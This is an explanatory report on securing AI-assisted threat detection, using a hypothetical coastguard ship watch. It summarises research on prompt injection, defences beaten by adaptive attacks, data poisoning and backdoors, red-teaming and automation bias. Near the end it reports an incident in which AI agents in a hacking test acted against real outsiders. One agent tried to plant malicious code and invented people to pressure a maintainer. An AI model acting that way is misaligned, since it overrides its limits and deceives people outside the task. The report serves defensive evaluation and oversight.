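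Researchers have studied deliberate evasion closely in image recognition, where they alter a picture until a model misclassifies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. A smuggler at sea has less freedom than someone editing a picture, because he still has to reach the beach. The image results therefore don't predict how often evasion would work at sea, but they are a good reason to doubt a supplier who says nobody can fool its detector.

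Models can also have weaknesses that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model that learns to associate cows with grass. A ship model might learn that vessels calling at a certain port are harmless, because nearly all such vessels in the stored data were. A smuggler who noticed this could stop at that port to make the model less likely to flag the ship.

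A smuggler can learn what to change by watching how the coastguard responds. He could send harmless ships on odd courses and see which ones patrols board. Adding random boardings would hardly hide which ships the system had flagged. If the coastguard boarded 18 random ships a day, a given ship would have about a 1 in 5,500 chance of being among them, so the owner of a boarded ship could be almost sure that the system had flagged it. Boarding only some of the flagged ships helps more. Suppose patrols board a random half of them and the coastguard quietly follows the rest. A smuggler who starts with even odds that the system flags a certain manoeuvre would, after one voyage without a boarding, still think there was a one-in-three chance. After five such voyages he would put it at 3 per cent. This gives the coastguard more time before he learns what the system flags, but it lets some flagged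 ships sail on.

An adversary can also create false alarms. If 200 fishing boats made strange manoeuvres on the night of a landing, officers would have 218 alarms to check instead of 18. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 36 hours instead of three, and the smuggler's ship might be near the end of the queue.

The best defence against a false signal is evidence that the adversary doesn't control. Satellite radar can show a ship even if its transponder sends false information, although it can't show the ship's cargo. Developers can also train a detector on examples designed to evade it. Nasr and colleagues say that in image recognition this gave meaningful protection only when the training process kept searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack covered by that search.

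### Instructions hidden in monitored material

Prompt injection is text in a model's input data that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker only has to write something the system will read, such as a message, a log entry or a shipping document. In the ship watch, the time-series model reads only numbers and can't follow instructions, but the language model reads documents, some of them written by the people under suspicion. An injection in one of these documents could make the language model leave out a radar image or lower its estimate of the threat.

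The best measured evidence comes from a public competition that the company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and US governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. Each attempt placed text in something the model would read during an ordinary task, such as an email or a web page. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and its answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make the model mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An officer would be just as badly off if the model left the radar image out of an assessment.

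Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). A persistent attacker would be much more likely to succeed at least once. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have better than even odds of at least one success after 139 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 or eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

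Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single message, because contestants could see the preceding conversation and the tools the model had used in it, and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A smuggler would see only whether a patrol came. But the rates average attempts by beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker could exceed them. The rates are also out of date as a guide to particular models. The competition ran several more times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

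Published defences have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's rules. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. One defence marks the text that the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, while attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

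Filters, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, did little better. Attacks adapted to the filters got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and past a fourth 71 per cent. The attackers could see each filter's score, which a smuggler could not. Filters are still worth having because they are easy to install and stop some crude attacks.

Limiting what a successful injection can do is safer. The coastguard could stop the language model from clearing any alarm, but officers would then have to check about 1,000 false alarms a day, nearly all of which the model now clears. A compromise is to let the model clear a ship only on evidence that outsiders can't write, such as the coastguard's own radar images. Ships with no such evidence would still go to an officer.

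### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change a model's behaviour. It can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker has to get material into the data a developer collects, and for language models much of that data comes from the public web.

Poisoning a large language model can take as few documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion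 parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 created a working backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An agency that fine-tunes a model for its own work therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute a few poisoned examples.

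The study has important limits. The models it trained from scratch learned a simple behaviour that anyone would notice, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, infer that a small number of samples could poison models "of any size", but the largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case outside the laboratory: in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later allowed users to bypass the model's safety rules.

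An adversary could also poison the coastguard's own records. In the earlier example, only three of the 999 stored scores were as high as the slowing tanker's, so its p-value was 0.004, below the system's 0.01 threshold, and the system raised an alarm. If seven of the other stored scores came from harmless ships that an adversary had sent on strange courses, ten would be at least as high as the tanker's. The p-value would rise to 0.011, and the system would not flag the tanker. The coastguard could keep every flagged track out of the store, but the store would then contain fewer unusual tracks than real traffic does, and false alarms would increase. Limiting how many tracks one owner can contribute is a better precaution, though shell companies can hide who owns a ship.

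Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the test cases won't contain the trigger. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop other ways to detect backdoors. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two methods that emerged. One searches a model's weights for statistical oddities, but it became much less effective as models grew. The other, arguably more successful, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, but it takes a great deal of computing power. Detectors also tended to overfit, working well on models like those in their training data and less well on others.

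A clean scan does not guarantee that a model has no backdoor, because detectors may miss backdoors that work only some of the time. A smuggler who makes many voyages might accept a backdoor that works half the time. In one TrojAI experiment, testers took four detectors that had perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones when every backdoor worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When they tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, less reliable backdoors had been only slightly harder to find.

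The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues call the security of today's large language models an unsolved problem. They also found that nobody can yet guarantee that a backdoor has been completely removed. If a supplier keeps the model on its own servers, an agency can't inspect the weights.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences, all of which they consider underdeveloped: securing the systems on which developers build models, auditing training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use. Only monitoring is designed for the possibility that the other three have failed. In the ship watch, a second model from a different supplier could check a sample of the ships that the first one cleared. But both suppliers may have trained their models on the same poisoned web pages, so the models' agreement would be weaker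 evidence than it seems.

### Compromised suppliers, tools and updates

A dishonest employee at a supplier, or an intruder in its network, could directly alter the model's weights, the alarm threshold or the software that displays alerts. A change that hid a single ship would barely affect any accuracy score. Files from public sites carry a similar risk. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 press report of 100 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that could run malicious code on a user's computer.

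The US National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies have issued a series of guides on these threats. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) introduces one on running AI systems that somebody else developed. In May 2025, the NSA (2025) released a second, on the data that AI systems learn from and use. It covers three categories of risk, including the data supply chain, and makes ten recommendations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

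A third guide, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published on 16 October 2025, covers the whole supply chain. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists the six components it covers: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The guide is meant to help buyers decide what to ask suppliers, but each organisation has to decide which measures to put first. An official can use it as a checklist for suppliers' answers, but the agency still has to test whether the protections work.

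Digital signatures can prove that a file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier's copy was clean. The coastguard should also run each new version beside the old one for a while and investigate the tracks on which they disagree. This could expose a change that hides certain ships, if one of those ships sails during the trial. Delaying the new version is also risky, because it may fix a weakness that attackers already know about.

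### Would it help to keep commercial models out?

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that using commercial foundation models for military intelligence, surveillance and targeting creates risks. Developers train these models on public and private data that includes personal information, then adapt them with military data. Adversaries can use the same commercial models to gather intelligence from the personal data in them and to study the model underlying a military system. Even without the weights, attackers can recover some training data by querying a model. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that militaries may need to insulate their AI systems from commercial models altogether.

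Agencies don't use these models as the public does. They can reduce the risk by running them on closed networks, adapting them to the task and restricting who may use them. A closed network stops outsiders from querying the military version and makes it harder to send stolen data out, while access controls limit how many people could misuse the model.

Running a model on a closed network doesn't remove a backdoor already in its weights. Prompt injections can also reach the model, because the system has to read material from outside the network. Adapting the model may weaken a backdoor without removing it, and an adversary could also poison the new training data. Access controls do little against insiders with legitimate access. Reese and colleagues note that such insiders can more easily plant triggers, poison data or steal weights.

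An adversary can also practise on the public version of a model that an agency has adapted. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a program to write prompt injections against one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then tried it on six other models it had not been trained against. Against the newer GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded within ten tries in 47 per cent of test cases. An agency's adapted model may well be closer to its public version than those models are to one another.

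Insulation is therefore a reasonable goal where an agency can achieve it, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. Reese and colleagues found that attackers can put backdoors in nearly any kind of AI model, and warn that this can happen even when an organisation develops a model on its own premises. A coastguard could train its own time-series model on stored tracks, which would remove the risk from a commercial supplier's training data. But it has far too little text to train a capable language model, so it would have to use a commercial one or do without.

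### What a red-team test can show

A red team looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. It should know how the defences work, because a determined adversary may find out from former staff, other customers who bought the same product, or published research. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time on a harmless task and compares the two runs. Attacks succeeded 95 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the defence fully, and 76 per cent of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

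A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how often real adversaries would find it, since they may have less knowledge or time. If the red team fails, that shows only that those people did not find a weakness with the tools and time they had.

Yin and colleagues' main experiment shows that a model can resist two of the best existing automated attackers and still be vulnerable to a better one. The two attackers made ten attempts at each of 560 test cases on GPT-5.6-Luna, and neither succeeded once. If those 5,600 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.05 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the attackers tested. The researchers then trained a new attacker, starting from a small open-weight model. It succeeded in 70 per cent of single attempts, and at least once in ten tries in 94 per cent of cases. Against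 GPT-5.6-Terra, where the older attackers had also scored zero, its success rates were 18 and 45 per cent.

People are also still better than programs at some of this work. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. A report that nobody broke in is therefore of little use without details of who tried, what they knew, how long they had and which version they attacked. If the supplier then fixes a weakness, the team has to look for new attacks, because repeating the old ones can show only that those no longer work.

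The effort a successful attack took is often more informative than a pass or a fail. If breaking the ship watch took experts three months and inside knowledge, a cigarette smuggler probably wouldn't try it, though a foreign intelligence service might. The coastguard should also test what happens after a successful attack. Testers could force the language model to clear a ship they know is a threat, then see whether the radar, the second model or an officer catches it.

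## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of the system's errors, but seeing its verdict can make them worse at it. In one experiment, security analysts who saw an AI agent's verdicts missed 46 per cent of the threats it had wrongly cleared, while analysts working without it missed 17 per cent. Reviewers who see only alarms also can't catch threats the system never flagged. An agency therefore has to test its officers and its model together, including on cases where the model is wrong.

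### What review adds and what it costs

The detector in the hypothetical ship watch raises about 1,009 alarms a day, 9 of them real. Suppose the coastguard stops the language model from clearing alarms, as a precaution against prompt injection, and officers review every one. At five minutes each, half the time assumed earlier for a check, the reviews would take 84 hours a day, or more than ten officers on eight-hour shifts. Suppose also that the officers dismiss 95 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly dismiss 20 per cent of the real ones.

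| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms a day | 9 | 7.2 |
| False alarms a day | 1,000 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 13% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 72% |

With human review, patrols would go after 50 harmless ships a day instead of 1,000, but the number of threats that get through would rise from 1 a day to 2.8. Review would therefore help a coastguard a lot if its main concern is wrongful boardings, but would make things worse if its main concern is finding bombs.

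Raising the detector's threshold would also reduce false alarms, and it needs no staff. The stricter threshold in the earlier example caught 6 threats a day with 10 false alarms. Each day, human review catches 1.2 more threats than that, but it leaves 40 more false alarms and takes 84 hours of work, or about 70 hours for each extra threat.

If the language model screened the alarms first, the two models together would catch 81 per cent of threats, as in the earlier example. If officers then wrongly dismissed 20 per cent of the remaining real alarms, the detection rate would fall to 65 per cent.

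These figures hold only if somebody reads every alarm. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of the teams handling companies' security alerts could not keep up with them, and reports that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. If the coastguard could staff only 42 of the 84 hours and officers read alarms in random order, the detection rate would fall to 36 per cent.

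### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. An officer makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, such as sending a patrol after a ship whose papers are in order. Ignoring a suspicious ship because the system raised no alarm is an error of omission. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification functions of the US Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts that established practice had been to default to the automated settings.

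The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's output despite good evidence that it is reliable. When the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Officers on the ship watch have good reason to ignore alarms, because an officer who dismissed every one unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. An officer could review 96 alarms in an eight-hour shift, and on average fewer than one would be real. Attention also fades during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In the last hours of a night shift, officers may therefore wrongly dismiss more than the assumed 20 per cent of real alarms.

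### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment on automation bias in a national security task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice from what was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

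People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures count both good and bad changes, so they don't show how often the advice misled people.

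Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results is better evidence that experience helps. Among people who had done poorly in practice, they looked at changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. These changes were improvements about half the time for people with the least AI background, and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most. However, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin, so an officer who knows ships has more reason than they did to trust his first answer.

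In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. The paper's regression gives an 8 per cent chance that a cadet would follow the advice when it was wrong, and an 18 per cent chance for someone in the comparison group.

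Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent respectively. Kahn and colleagues count these rejections as algorithm aversion, but the figures probably overstate it. They describe counting only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer, yet their total of 516 cadet trials is about the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 524). If they counted all those rounds, the 44.4 per cent includes many cases where cadets kept an answer that was already right.

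The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent during practice against 52 per cent for the public. They remained less likely to follow wrong advice after the regression adjusted for this. But the study can't show that their training was the reason, because the public answered three years earlier and came from nine countries.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent compared with 4.6 per cent), while the description made almost no difference to the public. Telling trained officers about a system's test results can therefore change how much they rely on it, but this is useful only if the results are sound. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

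### Security analysts with an AI agent

Neither aircraft experiment could measure errors of omission, but Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested something close to them with professionals. Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's own AI agent, which judges whether reported emails are phishing (attempts to trick the recipient into giving away a password or opening something harmful). He had 167 outside analysts sort 25 emails each. One group worked without the agent, a second saw its verdicts and reasons, and a third received the emails in an order set by the agent but did not know that an AI was involved.

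The agent made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono planted some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible justification. Each analyst's queue contained one threat that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts right without the agent | Analysts right when shown the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a threat | 82% | 88% |
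| Correctly cleared a harmless email | 65% | 86% |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | 52% | 46% |
| Wrongly cleared a threat | 83% | 54% |

Only the differences on cleared emails were statistically significant. Analysts checked the agent's alarms about as carefully as they would have checked the emails without it, but they often accepted its clearances. This was partly reasonable, since Bono had told them that 95 per cent of clearances were correct. Trusting the clearances helped analysts judge harmless emails correctly, but it also led them to miss more of the few threats the agent had wrongly cleared.

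Whether seeing the verdict reduces missed threats depends on how many threats the agent catches. Let r be the share it catches. At Bono's rates, the two groups would miss these percentages of all threats:

with the verdict: 12r + 46(1 − r)

without it: 18r + 17(1 − r)

Analysts miss the same share of threats with or without the agent's verdict when r, the share of threats the agent catches, is about 0.83. If the agent catches 95 per cent of threats, seeing its verdict lowers the share analysts miss from 18 to 14 per cent. If it catches only 60 per cent, the share they miss rises from 18 to 26 per cent. The break-even point is rough, because the difference between 12 and 18 per cent could be due to chance and analysts might trust a worse agent less.

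Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared. He estimates that they would then find 3.1 to 6.5 times as many threats per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and the share of emails that are malicious. However, every threat the agent wrongly clears would get through. His test also demanded much less of the analysts' attention than the ship watch would, because one email in five was malicious and the queue held only 25.

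Other evidence about language models in security work is thinner. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people helped by a model were better at spotting phishing but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder tasks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 working analysts asked a model over ten months. Most were about routine, low-risk tasks such as interpreting technical data, according to Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025). The low risk limits the harm a wrong answer can do, but a record of questions can't show how many wrong answers the analysts believed.

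### Maven and human analysts

A widely quoted comparison tested how well human analysts and Maven, a military AI system, identify objects such as vehicles in images. War on the Rocks reports that, as of 2024, the analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time and Maven 60 per cent, in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The figures probably first appeared in Bloomberg's reporting in early 2024. They predate the current models, and nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed. They also do not measure how well a language model assesses threats.

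Accuracy also depends on the task. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an early Maven algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate at picking out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The corps's 60 per cent came years later, but the two tests are too different to show that the software got worse.

Even up-to-date scores for analysts and Maven separately would not show how well they work together. If their errors in the corps's evaluations were independent, at least one of them would be right on 94 per cent of objects (1 − 0.16 × 0.40). The analyst would reach that score only by choosing the right answer every time the two differed. An analyst who always deferred to Maven would score 60 per cent, compared with the 84 per cent analysts achieved alone.

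Analysts may also have little time to decide. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, as cited by GZERO Media (2026), says that adding language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. War on the Rocks mentions an official goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. According to Kahn and colleagues, the 18th Airborne Corps needed twenty staff for targeting with Maven. If twenty people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

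### How to test officers and model together

The coastguard should compare officers working alone, the model working alone and officers working with the model. All three are necessary because officers with the model might do better than officers alone but worse than the model alone. Review would then add both cost and errors. Peck reports in Military Times that the Pentagon plans a test system that will make the same three-way comparison. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested a model both alone and as an assistant, using 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In the ship watch, testers should assign files to officers at random, so that different officers judge the same file under different conditions and nobody sees it twice.

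The test needs planted errors because real ones are too rare to measure. If the model wrongly clears one threat in ten, a test with 30 real threats will contain about three of these errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted false information that imitated hallucinations, outdated facts and the effects of prompt injection. The coastguard could plant an invented owner or an old registry entry, then record whether the officer opened the registry before accepting the assessment. The coastguard should report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, then weight them by how often each occurs in use, as in the calculation with Bono's figures.

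Real threats should also be as rare in the test as they are at work, which makes the test expensive. To see how officers handle 100 real threats at that rate, the coastguard would need about 11,200 alarms and 930 hours of review. The test should run for whole shifts at the normal pace, so that testers can compare officers' performance in the first hour with the last. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers slightly more often in harder rounds, but those rounds both gave people less time and obscured more of the aircraft, so the coastguard should change only the time limit when it tests the effect of time pressure.

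### Which safeguards help

An officer could record a judgement before seeing the model's. This should make it harder to accept the model's verdict without thinking, but evidence that it does is lacking. The aircraft experiments could not test this, because every participant who received advice had answered first. The practice is still worth adopting because it would let the coastguard count how often the model's verdict corrects an officer and how often it misleads one.

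Showing officers the evidence is safer than showing them the model's argument. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested raters with several kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, showing its judgement with evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct answer by more than half, compared with no help. Help that left out the model's judgement did not make raters do significantly worse. Some differences between the kinds of help were small, so their ranking is uncertain. Evidence is still safer to show because an officer can judge a radar image or registry entry directly, while a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

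However, withholding the model's verdict could lead officers to mistake more harmless tracks for threats. If they made errors at the same rate as Bono's analysts, they would misjudge about 350 of every 1,000 harmless tracks without the verdict and about 140 with it. A coastguard might therefore show the verdict on most files and withhold it on a random sample of cleared ones.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also recommends training. The cadets' results are consistent with training being helpful, but a proper test would randomly assign which officers receive it.

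Seeded cases, which are test files mixed into the normal queue, can measure attention and help maintain it. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Adding two seeded threats a day to the ship watch would hardly change how rare threats are, and would give 60 results a month. If officers caught 48 of them, the 95 per cent interval for their detection rate would run from roughly 68 to 89 per cent. The software has to identify each seeded case as a test before anyone sends a patrol. The files also have to look like real ones, or officers will learn to spot the tests and the score will be a poor measure of how well they detect smugglers.

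## When should the system be allowed to act on a threat?

A system should act only when a threat is probable enough to justify the harm that acting would do if the case were harmless. A probability of a few per cent may justify blocking a network account, which an administrator can restore in minutes, but it is far too low to justify firing on a ship. An agency also has to restrict what the system can do, because in 2026 several AI models with internet access took harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

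### Five levels of authority

Officers can prevent a wrong action only if the system waits for their decision before acting, which depends on how much authority the agency gives it.

| Level | Suspicious login on a network | Silent tanker in the hypothetical ship watch |
|---|---|---|
| Rank cases | The system puts the login at the top of an analyst's queue | It puts the tanker at the top of the officer's list |
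| Recommend | It suggests blocking the account | It suggests sending a patrol |
| Act after approval | It blocks the account once the analyst agrees | It sends the order to a patrol boat once the officer agrees |
| Act unless stopped | It blocks the account in two minutes unless the analyst objects | It diverts a surveillance drone in ten minutes unless the officer objects |
| Act alone | It blocks the account and reports afterwards | It orders a satellite radar image and reports afterwards |

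Even ranking has consequences. If officers have time for only half of the alarms, the ranking determines which ships nobody looks at.

Letting the system act unless an officer stops it gives less protection than it seems to. The supplier's detector raises about 1,009 alarms a day, or one every 86 seconds. If one officer is on duty at all times and needs five minutes per alarm, the coastguard can consider 288 a day. The system would act on the other 71 per cent before anyone had time to consider them.

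The harm from a wrong action depends on how easily someone can undo it. If the system wrongly blocks the account of an analyst on leave, she loses a few minutes if the help desk is open and a weekend's work if it isn't. The coastguard can recall a patrol boat, but it can't recover the fuel the boat burned or the hours in which another stretch of sea went unwatched, and it can't undo a boarding.

In spring 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on AI agents. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agencies advise organisations to introduce agents in increments and keep reassessing them. According to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, they also recommend starting with low-risk uses and not granting broad access to sensitive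 data or critical systems. For the ship watch, this means raising the system's authority for one action at a time. The system might order radar images without approval while an officer still approves every patrol.

### How probable a threat must be

Let p be the probability that a case is a real threat, C the cost of acting against a harmless one, and L the loss from failing to act against a real one. Acting has an average cost of (1 − p)C, because it does harm only if the case is harmless. Not acting has an average cost of pL. Acting is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

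p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that missing a smuggler is 20 times as bad as intercepting an innocent ship. Interception is then justified only if the probability that a ship is smuggling exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The supplier's detector has a precision of 0.9 per cent, so an alarm from it doesn't justify an interception. If patrols intercepted all 1,009 flagged ships, they would stop nine smugglers and prevent losses of 180C, but do 1,000C of harm to innocent crews, where C is the harm from intercepting one innocent ship.

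An alarm that doesn't justify an interception can still justify a check, because a check does much less harm. Suppose an interception does as much harm as 50 ten-minute checks, and a missed smuggler as much as 1,000. A check is then justified when the probability of a real threat is above about 0.1 per cent, assuming that the check would reveal the threat.

A check can also find enough evidence to justify an interception. In the earlier example, the radar image of a second ship alongside the tanker would raise the probability of smuggling from 0.9 per cent to 31 per cent. Much weaker evidence would be enough, because evidence six times more likely to appear if the ship is a smuggler than if it is harmless would raise the probability above the 4.8 per cent needed for an interception.

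In the earlier example of human review, 13 per cent of the 57 alarms that officers passed on each day were real, which is also above the threshold. But if the coastguard has ten boats, sending one after a case with a 13 per cent chance of being real may leave none for a case with a 31 per cent chance, and C then has to include the loss from the ship that gets away.

The language model may be poorly calibrated, so the coastguard should apply the threshold to the share of similar ships that proved to be threats rather than to the model's own estimate.

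Speed matters because some of the loss can occur while the system waits for approval. If a share d of the loss occurs in that time and the reviewer always decides correctly, the expected loss is pdL from waiting and (1 − p)C from acting at once. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an intruder is using an account, L is again 20C, and half the damage would happen in the ten minutes an analyst needs. The expected loss is 3C from waiting and 0.7C from blocking the account immediately, so the system should block it and let the analyst review the decision afterwards. A tanker twelve hours from the coast will do almost no harm in ten minutes, so the system should wait for the officer to approve the patrol, however high the probability of a threat is.

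The hardest decisions are both urgent and irreversible, as in missile defence. A coastguard with twelve hours can respond to a weak alarm by gathering more evidence, but a missile crew with seconds has only the system's output and earlier test results on its errors. The agency therefore needs much stronger test evidence before it lets a missile-defence system fire, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 show.

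### What the calculation leaves out

An action can be unlawful even when the threat is highly probable. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a government ship can generally board a foreign merchant vessel on the high seas without consent only on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or lack of nationality. Drug smuggling isn't one of these grounds, so the coastguard would usually need permission from the state whose flag the tanker flies, even if it were certain that there were drugs on board.

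The formula also treats C as a fixed number, but another country may respond to a wrong interception. Suppose that stopping a foreign navy's supply ship by mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a clash 100,000 times as harmful as the interception itself. This adds 100C to the average harm of a mistake and raises the threshold from 4.8 to 83 per cent. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the threshold depends almost entirely on a guess. If the other navy has a similar system, an approaching patrol boat may raise that system's estimate of the threat, and the response may in turn raise the estimate made by the coastguard's system.

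Some harms should not be weighed by formula. At a probability of exactly 4.8 per cent, 20 of every 21 intercepted ships are harmless, and the formula does not include whose ships they are. If the model links one nationality with smuggling, patrols could repeatedly stop the same innocent crews. The case is even clearer for killing. If an official decided that firing on an innocent crew was ten times as bad as missing a smuggler, the threshold for firing would be about 91 per cent, so up to 9 per cent of the crews fired on could be innocent. An agency should first list the actions the system may never take, and use the threshold only to choose among the rest.

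### Actions that nobody asked for

So far, the system has taken only actions that the agency chose for it. A language model with tools, such as software for running code or sending messages, can also take actions the agency didn't choose. The best-documented case is in *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government.

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused,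 and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter out misuse for hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task, but agents also went beyond the task when the prompt was correct.

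The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs, but that is weak evidence that they never would. Even if the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the group's rate of such actions at about 7 per cent. The runs were not all independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

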